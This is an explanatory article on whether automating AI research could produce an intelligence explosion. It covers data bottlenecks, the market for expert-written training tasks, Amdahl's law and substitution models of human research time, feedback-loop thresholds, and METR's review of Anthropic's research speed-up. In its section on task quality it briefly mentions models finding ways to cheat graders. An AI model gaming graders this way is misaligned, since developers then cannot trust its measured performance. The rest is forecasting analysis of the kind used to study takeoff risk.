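The 4,633 training examples were practice programs written by DeepSeek-V4 Flash, along with some questions and answers, open-ended exercises and tutorial programs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them for about 35 minutes on one chip. On 664 tasks with a single correct output, it scored 97.7% without documentation. The best large model scored 75.5% with a syntax guide, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash scored 62.3%.

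The small model was less impressive on tasks from a human-written tutorial, solving 6 of the 41 that Chargeishvili could check automatically, while the best large model solved 9. People had also supplied the checker (Form itself), the manual and the tutorial. An AI system that invented a programming language could probably write all three. With a new way to train neural networks, the syntax is easy, but a researcher also has to run experiments to learn when the method works and why it fails.

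### Why a constant handicap doesn't stop acceleration

Davidson's central claim is that both problems slow every step by about the same proportion. Once AI is above the human-quality ceiling, no step can draw on better human data, and every new paradigm starts without an existing literature. Each step takes longer than it otherwise would, but if each step was already shorter than the one before, that remains true.

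Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes half as long as the one before:

$$12 + 6 + 3 + \dots = \frac{12}{1-\frac{1}{2}} = 24 \text{ months}$$

If every step takes 50% longer, they last 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, and the total is 36 months. In general, if the first step would take $T$ months, each step takes a fraction $q$ of the time of the one before, and the handicap multiplies every step by $c$, then for $q < 1$

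$$\text{total} = \frac{cT}{1-q}$$

The handicap multiplies the total but doesn't change $q$, which determines whether progress accelerates. Real progress would have a finite number of steps, so the exact total matters less than whether the steps keep getting shorter.

Other kinds of handicap give different results:

| Handicap | Length of successive steps, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, … | 24 |
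| Every step takes 50% longer | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3, … | 36 |
| 50% longer, then 100%, 150%, 200%, … | 18, 12, 7.5, 4.5, … | 48 |
| Multiplier grows by half each step (1.5, 2.25, 3.4, …) | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6, … | 72 |
| Multiplier doubles each step (2, 4, 8, …) | 24, 24, 24, 24, … | No limit |
| Every step takes two extra months | 14, 8, 5, 3.5, … | No limit |

A growing handicap stops acceleration only if it grows at least as fast as the steps would otherwise shrink. A fixed delay added to every step also stops it, even if the delay looks small at first. Two extra months make little difference to a 12-month step, but no later step can take less than two months, however good the AI becomes.

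People don't work faster when AI improves. If each new method needs two months of data from human experts, that delay stays at two months even as the rest of the work speeds up. The constant-handicap argument, which treats the delay as a fixed percentage, therefore works only if AI can produce and check the data without waiting for people. Davidson expects human experts to keep contributing until well into the intelligence explosion, but not to be indispensable.

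Some handicaps might also grow. *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* points to a lack of suitable data for training models on projects that last months. A person takes six months to demonstrate a six-month project. If each advance requires training on projects twice as long, the wait for human demonstrations doubles each time. AI might produce its own examples of long programming projects, since it could finish them much faster than a person, but it couldn't do this for projects that have to wait for a harvest or a building permit.

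### If the steps weren't getting shorter

The argument also assumes that progress would accelerate without the handicap. If each step would take 12 months with no handicap, a 50% handicap makes each one take 18, and progress doesn't accelerate in either case. METR, which measures AI capabilities, treats this as the main question in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026): whether feedback from better models to further improvements is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. It doesn't treat the existence of some feedback as enough to settle the question.

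Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from past progress that feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. But Davidson now says that a large part of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. If developers improved the data partly by spending more on human experts, an estimate that credits all the progress to research overstates the feedback. Correcting the error could raise $q$ as well as $c$, and a high enough $q$ would rule out acceleration.

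Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. That is his judgement rather than a result of the series, which can't be used to work out how large the handicap is.

### Outside code and mathematics

In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer, Tom Reed argues that the delay could be much longer. Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, points out that AI research itself includes many skills that people learn on the job, from designing experiments to running huge computing clusters and manufacturing chips. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done.

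Reed imagines that every employee of the chip maker TSMC wears a camera, explains their work aloud and helps when the AI gets stuck. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings just to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that they would then need time to learn how to use this kind of data. He thinks such delays could add several years. They resemble the fixed delays in the table more than a constant percentage, so they directly challenge Davidson's argument.

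Reed (2026) also argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating research isn't enough to produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In his view, AI researchers confined to a data centre would keep improving on the measures available there, without a matching improvement in the world outside.

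AI-generated (synthetic) data may not make up for a shortage of human-made data. According to a Transformer article, models can't generate realistic data about messy situations until they understand them, and can't understand them without such data. The article gives self-driving cars as an example of slow learning. AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but self-driving cars have taken decades because safety and practical constraints limit how quickly developers can try things on real roads.

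Davidson replies that trained models transfer poorly between tasks but learning methods transfer well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method could learn both. He expects AI to use tasks on computers to find a method that learns as efficiently as people do, and then to apply that method elsewhere. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such data with an AI developer, but he thinks many would agree if only they could use the resulting system.

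AlphaZero shows that a method can transfer to new tasks, but in all three of its games an exact simulator supplied millions of fast, correct results. A method that depends on such feedback could work for chess and shogi and still fail in a hospital. Davidson proposes testing new methods on very different digital tasks and on a few real ones, which would help show how widely they transfer. Researchers would still have to wait for results where feedback is slow.

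### The market for expert-made tasks

Developers currently pay people to fill the gaps. They buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and tasks to perform in them, each with an automatic grader. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, collected prices and opinions from 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them:

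| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, much less than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

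Mercor hires experts for AI developers. Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later and $3 billion in October 2026. According to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, reported sales of $250 million in the latest month. These are gross figures, and 茄子 reports that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. Not all of the revenue comes from the developers of leading models, so it overstates what those developers spend on experts.

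### Lasting dependence or a temporary build-up

We can't tell from rising spending whether the dependence will last. A railway company spends more and more while it builds its network, then much less once the network is finished. Spending on training data would also rise at first if developers were building a stock they could reuse indefinitely.

Some human-made data can be bought once and reused. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites, which it can reuse for later models. Mercor (2025) made the same point about skills, arguing that filing a tax return is a recurring cost, while teaching a model to file one is a fixed cost.

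Tasks stop being useful sooner than the environments that contain them. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to succeed at a task at least 2–3% of the time at first, and one said that developers might drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Developers usually use a task only a couple of times in a training run, according to an interview with Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments. Tasks are therefore a recurring input, even though an environment is mostly a one-off input.

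Mathematics and coding, the first subjects in this market, are a better guide than total spending. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the market for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. Another, the founder of a start-up that builds environments, said mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Demand for coding tasks is still strong, but it has moved from fixing isolated bugs towards doing an engineer's whole job. Two subjects are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that developers finish with one kind of task and then buy a harder one.

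Foody (2026) expects this to continue. He writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve, and that the United States alone has more than 800 occupations with work on which nobody has yet tested AI. He has an obvious interest in saying so. His claim is also compatible with a fixed cost, since a company can pay once for each skill and still have thousands of skills to pay for. The spending would go on for a long time but eventually end, unless the jobs keep changing.

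Mercor's own forecasts suggest it will use less human labour per dollar of revenue. It reportedly expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractors' pay and other direct costs would then fall from 67% of revenue to 44%. Total payments to experts could still grow if revenue rose faster than that share fell.

### How far AI now makes these tasks

AI can already produce training environments in large numbers. *Agent-World* (2026) describes two main approaches. In one, a language model simulates the environment's responses. In the other, it writes a program or database that responds by fixed rules, along with tasks and an automatic reward. *SPADE* (2026) trains one model to design environments while another learns to solve them, so the difficulty can increase as the solver improves.

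The computing needed to turn existing tasks into new environments costs very little. In *Envs-FORGE* (2026), four methods each used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens (fragments of text) to produce 100 environments that passed automatic checks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes a price of $15 per million tokens. At that price, each environment would cost about 40 cents, compared with hundreds of dollars for a typical task from a human expert.

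They aren't equivalent, however. *Envs-FORGE* started from tasks that someone had already verified. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes a trade-off between two kinds of starting material. Real software projects and websites lead to more realistic tasks, but only where such sources exist. Abstract lists of topics let a system generate far more tasks, but those tasks are less connected to real work.

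Bad tasks also waste computing power. Mechanize estimates that training on one task costs about $2,400 over the task's lifetime, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens in each of five training runs. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it benefits from a high estimate, but this cost would explain why a developer might pay $1,000 for a good task when it could generate a poor one for less than a dollar.

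People still do most of the quality control. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, including whether they had secretly used a language model to write it. Graders also need many rounds of correction before models stop finding ways to cheat. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI developers, told Transformer that going too fast will "just produce slop". His company needs specialists in attacking AI systems to write its security tasks, and the supply of such specialists is limited.

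## How human research time limits progress in models of automated AI development

An AI developer can run short of researchers as well as the specialists who write and check training tasks. Researchers choose experiments, interpret the results and decide which changes to keep. Economists and forecasters have built mathematical models of how much the need for this human work limits automated AI development. The simplest use Amdahl's law, which comes from a 1967 argument by the computer architect Gene Amdahl about how much faster a program can run on many processors.

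### Amdahl's law

If a research project costs people 100 days of work, and AI does 80 days' worth of it 12 times as fast, AI's part takes 6.7 days. People still need 20 days for the rest, so the project takes 26.7 days, which is 3.75 times as fast as before. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, which is 5 times as fast as before.

Let $s$ be the share of the original work that people must still do, and let AI speed up the rest $k$ times. Then

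$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{k}}$$

However large $k$ becomes, the speed-up can't exceed $1/s$. The 20 days of human work take up three-quarters of the shortened project, so a laboratory's staff could be almost as busy as before even after it automates 80% of its work.

The share $s$ has to count working time rather than tasks. If AI takes over nineteen of twenty tasks, but the remaining one used to take half the time, $s$ is still 0.5.

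People's share of the work, $s$, can also fall from year to year. The table compares a laboratory where $s$ halves every year with one where people always do 4% of the work and only the rest of their share halves.

| Year | $s$, no floor | Speed-up if $k = 12$ | Ceiling ($1/s$) | $s$, 4% floor | Ceiling ($1/s$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3.75 | 5 | 20% | 5 |
| 1 | 10% | 5.7 | 10 | 12% | 8.3 |
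| 2 | 5% | 7.7 | 20 | 8% | 12.5 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 9.4 | 40 | 6% | 16.7 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 12.0 | 5,120 | 4.02% | 24.9 |

The two laboratories have very different prospects after ten years, but after one year people do 10% of the work in one and 12% in the other, a difference that would be hard to measure. A falling human share therefore can't show by itself that people will stop limiting progress. That depends on whether $s$ has a floor, which is the earlier question about $h_{\min}$ in another form.

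Progress can be fast even if research always needs some human work. If people always had to do 1% of the original work, research could still go up to 100 times as fast. AI can also help people do their part faster. If better summaries let reviewers decide twice as fast, the maximum speedup doubles, although people still make every decision.

### How easily AI work replaces human work

Amdahl's law assumes that no amount of AI work can make up for missing human work. Sometimes it can. A laboratory with nobody free to pick the best experiment might have AI run twenty mediocre ones instead. Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula for how much output each combination of inputs gives. A common type has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With human labour $H$, AI labour $M$ and equal weights, research output is

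$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} H^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} M^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily human and AI labour can replace each other. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the formula simplifies to $Y = 1/\left(\frac{1}{2H} + \frac{1}{2M}\right)$, and as $\sigma$ approaches 1 it becomes $Y = \sqrt{HM}$. The table keeps human labour at 1 and increases AI labour.

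| AI labour | Output, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Output, $\sigma = 1$ | Output, $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Unlimited AI labour only doubles output when substitution is hard, but it raises output without limit when substitution is easy. The middle column shows that human input can be necessary without capping output. With no people, $\sqrt{HM}$ is zero, but with even a small fixed number of people, output grows without limit as AI labour increases.

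The value of $\sigma$ for AI research is uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that models of AI-driven growth usually set it between 0.5 and 0.67. Those values are based on how machinery replaces labour across whole economies, which is only loosely related to how AI might replace a researcher.

In the CES table, automation never frees anyone for other work. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and lets people move to the ones that AI can't do. If people alone can do a share $s$ of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

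$$s^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With $s = 0.2$, the ceiling is 5 when $\sigma = 0$, as in Amdahl's law. It rises to 25 when $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 62 when $\sigma = 0.61$, because plentiful results from the automated tasks partly make up for scarce results from the others. Amdahl's law therefore gives the lowest ceiling in the range. But a ceiling still exists for any fixed $s$ above zero and any $\sigma$ below 1.

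### A feedback loop with people in it

These formulas give the effect of AI on research at one moment, but they leave out how faster research produces better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) represents the whole loop as a graph. Each arrow runs from an input to something it helps produce. The arrow's strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed.

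Their starting point is algorithmic efficiency, $A$. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a model to a given level, $A$ doubles. Researchers produce improvements in efficiency at a rate $\dot A$, and $A$ affects that rate by two routes:

- The current level of $A$ makes further improvements easier or harder to find. Usually they get harder, because researchers have already found the easy ones.
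- A higher $A$ raises the capabilities of AI systems, $C$, and more capable systems help to find the next improvements.

The strength of a route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strength of the whole loop is the sum of the routes. Progress accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

For example, $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ is the percentage by which improvements speed up when capabilities rise by 1%. In an invented example where the direct route has a strength of 0.3, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is 2 and $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ is 0.4, the total is $0.3 + 2 \times 0.4 = 1.1$. A 1% gain in efficiency then makes further gains arrive 1.1% faster, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising. If the total were exactly 1, the growth rate would stay constant, and if it were below 1, the rate would fall.

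This condition is met if progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the computing available for training never grew. It doesn't set human labour to zero, so a loop could meet it while people choose every experiment. A fully automated loop could also fail it, if improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

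Scarce human labour can weaken the effect of AI capabilities on further improvements. In the CES formula with $\sigma = 0.5$ and human labour at 1, the elasticity of output with respect to AI labour, $M$, is $1/(1+M)$. When AI and human labour are equal, 1% more AI labour raises output by 0.5%. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, the gain is 0.09%, and with a hundred times as much it is 0.01%. In the invented example, the loop stops being self-sustaining once $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ falls from 0.4 to below 0.35.

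The economist Charles Jones calls inputs like this weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In 2025, the economist Benjamin Jones applied similar reasoning to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite him for the claim that computing loses value in research if it grows out of proportion to human labour.

A loop can therefore pass the test for a while and fail it later. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It can also happen when AI speeds up only some kinds of research. If training has two stages that cost the same and AI can improve only one, making that stage free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and least with designing new architectures.

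A METR experiment compared AI agents with people at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People's work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, according to interviews with contributors. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Beyond that point, spending more on agents was no longer a substitute for human researchers on this task. The agents' results come from a single run on one well-known problem, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long this limit will last.

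### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, computing for experiments and computing for AI researchers into one measure of research effort, $R$. The condition then becomes

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the ratio of the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to that of research effort. Both efficiency and effort are estimated to have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.

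They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training computing grows by a factor of 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing. The remaining quantity, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the extra research effort from each further point, and it has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15.

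To meet the condition, a model that scores one point higher has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research that much more productive.

Nobody has directly measured how much engineers' productivity rises with each point a model gains, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Over 16 points, that averages $4^{1/16} = 1.09$, or 9% a point. To average 15% a point, the gain would have to be more than ninefold.

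Nine percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, and a gain in engineering raises total research output by a smaller amount because experiments also need computing. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2–4% per point in the same calculation.

However, an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the effect of each point has risen recently. Cunningham and colleagues say it has probably been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

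The threshold is as uncertain as the 9% estimate. The paper lists one estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using the tenfold figure in the formula more than doubles the first factor and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is decent evidence that the loop was not far above the threshold in mid-2026, but not that it was safely below.

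The basic condition also leaves out the revenue from more capable AI, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these links in a larger version of the graph. An AI industry could therefore accelerate through investment even if its research loop were too weak to cause acceleration on its own.

### Models where the human share shrinks but never reaches zero

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) applies Amdahl's law. If AI can do a fraction $f$ of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and each remaining task gets $1/(1-f)$ times as much human labour. In the model, $f$ is between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which means speed-ups of 1.33 to 2 times. As AI improves, $f$ approaches 1 but never reaches it.

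In the median simulation, AI does 99% of the work by 2032, and the people who remain count for a hundred times their number. Research doesn't go a hundred times as fast, though, because it also depends on computing. METR uses the formula

$$R = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}$$

where $L$ is human labour and $C$ is now computing. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, which is within the model's range, a hundredfold rise in effective labour multiplies research output by only 3.2. Most simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035, but part of that comes from growing inputs. Human labour doubles every year until 2029 in this model, and computing grows 2.6-fold a year. The forecast is therefore not one of self-sustaining acceleration. Its author also describes the parameter values as educated guesses, so the result is more useful as a demonstration that an irreducible need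 for people can coexist with very fast progress than as a guide to dates.

Tadepalli does ask about self-sustaining acceleration, with human labour and computing both fixed. In this model too, the share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero. An explosion is still possible if two rates of return both exceed 1:

$$r_C = \frac{g_\alpha}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}, \qquad r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}$$

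Here $g_\alpha$ is how fast the human-only share shrinks, $g_\nu$ is how fast the computing needed to run an AI researcher falls, and $g_R$ is how fast research effort grows. The condition on $r_C$ ensures that people don't become the limit. The condition on $r_E$ is needed because total computing is fixed, so if AI takes over more tasks without needing less computing to run, each task gets a smaller share.

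Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates $g_\alpha$ from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Since 2023, the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days. On the distribution of task lengths that Tadepalli uses, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Counting only the part of this growth that came from software, the human share would shrink to about a third of its size every year, faster than in the Amdahl example.

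The central estimates are about 3.5 for $r_C$ and 1.07 for $r_E$. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, but Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. The comparison between the conditions is more robust. The return on cheaper AI researchers was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, and the human share shrank too slowly in only about 15%. If this is right, a shortage of computing to run AI researchers is more likely to stop acceleration than limits on human research time are.

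But we can't use either model to determine whether the human share has a floor, because both assume that it doesn't. Tadepalli treats task length as the only measure of difficulty, so in this model a system that can do eight-hour tasks can also do any ten-minute task. A researcher may need only ten minutes to decide that a line of work isn't worth continuing, yet the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had six days and still judged this badly. If even a small share of research consists of short decisions that AI keeps getting wrong, people will still need to make them, even as AI becomes able to complete longer tasks.

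### Models where people drop out

Other forecasters assume that AI eventually does all the work. Davidson's 2023 model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) summarises, divides software and hardware research into many tasks. It forecasts how much effective compute must increase for AI to go from automating 20% of these tasks to automating all of them. In this model, research needs human work only until AI has automated every task.

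The study by Eth and Davidson starts from the point where AI research is already automated. Its conclusion that feedback could overcome diminishing returns therefore doesn't show how long people would limit progress before that point, or what would happen if the last few tasks were never automated.

The AI Futures model deals with the last tasks by treating research taste as a skill of its own. It has three stages:

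1. AI automates coding, so it can carry out experiments without programmers. People still choose the experiments.
2. AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. At that point, human researchers are obsolete.
3. AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

How long people stay useful depends mainly on how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes automated, and on how quickly it improves afterwards. Better taste also yields more progress from each experiment. In some simulations, this is enough to make AI progress accelerate without extra computing power, if taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find.

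The model lets forecasters reason about taste, but it provides little evidence about how fast AI acquires it. The forecasters say that only some parameter values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR also points out that coding automation follows a curve that levels off at 105% by default, a number it calls somewhat arbitrary. Because that ceiling is above 100%, the human share of coding must reach zero at some level of capability, whereas a ceiling of 99% would always leave people with at least 1%.

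Forethought uses a milestone called "AI-human parity", which doesn't require full automation. An AI company reaches it when its AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. Davidson guesses that people and AI working together at that point might make ten times as much progress as either would alone.

A tenfold speedup from two equal partners is plausible if they are good at different things. In a project with two parts, people might need one month for part A and ten for part B, while AI needs ten months for part A and one for part B. Either would take eleven months alone. If each does the part it is faster at, they finish in two months working one after the other, or in one month if they can work at the same time.

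So parity is a long way from the point where human researchers stop mattering. If Davidson's guess is right, a company that dismissed its researchers at parity would lose 90% of its speed, even though AI could continue the work without them.

### Two arguments that the loop is too weak

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI models will become central to AI development but expects progress to be more linear than explosive. He argues that recursive self-improvement depends on three assumptions: models can keep improving themselves, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three, and that adding agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste.

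One source of friction is that current agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, and a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. In his view, the best researchers get many ideas to work together and balance many measures at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. In Amdahl's terms, $s$ is larger than we would estimate by counting automated tasks.

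The experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner count somewhat against this, because their agents improved several benchmark scores together. But a model for the public has to do well on far more measures, some of which nobody has written down. Lambert's argument is a strong description of where people are needed now, but it is weaker as a forecast because Lambert doesn't explain why AI couldn't learn to balance measures as people do.

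Naam calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does research. According to OpenAI's internal data, its models completed, without human help, 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time stayed at about 15 minutes for the first seven months of 2026. Naam would have expected about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, based on general capability scores.

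An 86% success rate is not enough for long projects unless something catches the failures. If a project needs ten such tasks to succeed in a row, and failures are independent, it succeeds only 22% of the time. With a reliable automatic check after each task, AI could retry the tasks it failed, so the need for people depends on how many research tasks have such a check.

The 9% estimated by Cunningham and colleagues, more than half of the required 15%, relies on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. This makes Naam's estimate look much more pessimistic than theirs. With the gains of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey, the loop would have to be roughly four to seven times as strong, which is close to Naam's range. Much of the disagreement may depend on how well people can judge their own productivity.

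### Limits that would remain without people

Even if AI research no longer needed human labour, it would still need computing power. A laboratory uses chips to train new models, run experiments and run the AI systems that do the research. In the AI Futures model, further progress in automating coding matters less and less because experiments have to wait for chips.

Computing power for training may also be a limit. Davidson notes that some algorithmic advances work better in larger training runs, and that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training computing stopped growing. Forethought considers this a plausible reason a software intelligence explosion might not happen. Eth and Davidson put the return to software research between 1 and 4, where anything above 1 means acceleration. Halving those figures gives 0.5 to 2, so progress might or might not accelerate.

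Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, identifies a limit on how many AI researchers a project can use well at any moment. Some experiments can't start until others have finished, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work and combine their results. Most models instead assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

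Whether progress still accelerates then depends on how fast better tools and better organisation raise that maximum. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, nothing changes. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than AI technology, an explosion still happens, but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for steady growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks a technological explosion is still probable and says researchers have barely studied how fast the maximum rises.

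Replacing people with AI systems could at first loosen the limit set by human research time. These systems can share code and experiment logs immediately, and new copies need no further training. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, so a large group of them may explore a narrower range of ideas than a small group of people.

There is also the time it takes to go round the loop once. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress can't become infinitely fast at a finite date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a related result with a measure like the reproduction number of a disease:

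$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{d}$$

In this formula, $a$ is how much a better AI system could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and review, and $d$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements build on each other if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1. However much research takes place, the extra progress can grow by at most a factor of $\mathcal{R}$ in each cycle. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the extra progress can at most double every six months.

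People can affect both $\chi$ and the length of a cycle. Suppose $a/d$ is 1.5 and reviewers pass on 80% of the potential gain, so $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.2. If AI then produces so many proposals that reviewers can pass on only half of the gain, $\mathcal{R}$ falls to 0.75 and the loop no longer amplifies itself. Burtsev emphasises that people can stay heavily involved without causing this if they evaluate and integrate AI's contributions efficiently. Review can also lengthen cycles. If it takes two weeks, every cycle that has to wait for it takes at least two weeks. This resembles the fixed delays that undermine the argument about a constant data handicap.

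A shortage of researchers and a shortage of chips both slow progress, so it is hard to tell from the pace of research which one is the limit. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing for experiments to estimate how well each can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. The best test would give research teams random amounts of each, but that is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper approach of asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their computing, or both.

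## What laboratory records show about the human share of AI research

A laboratory's own records are a better check on these models than outsiders' guesses, but AI companies rarely share them. In 2026 Anthropic made an exception for METR, whose staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November.

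### What METR could see and what it could publish

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the list of data, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, growth in training compute, headcount, records that credit progress to particular staff, and internal documents on research that AI did autonomously.

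In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it, which they did. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on several central points. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities.

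Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but thought the redacted details would give other companies a roadmap. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic estimated a factor just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating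 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

### A doubled rate of improvement

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

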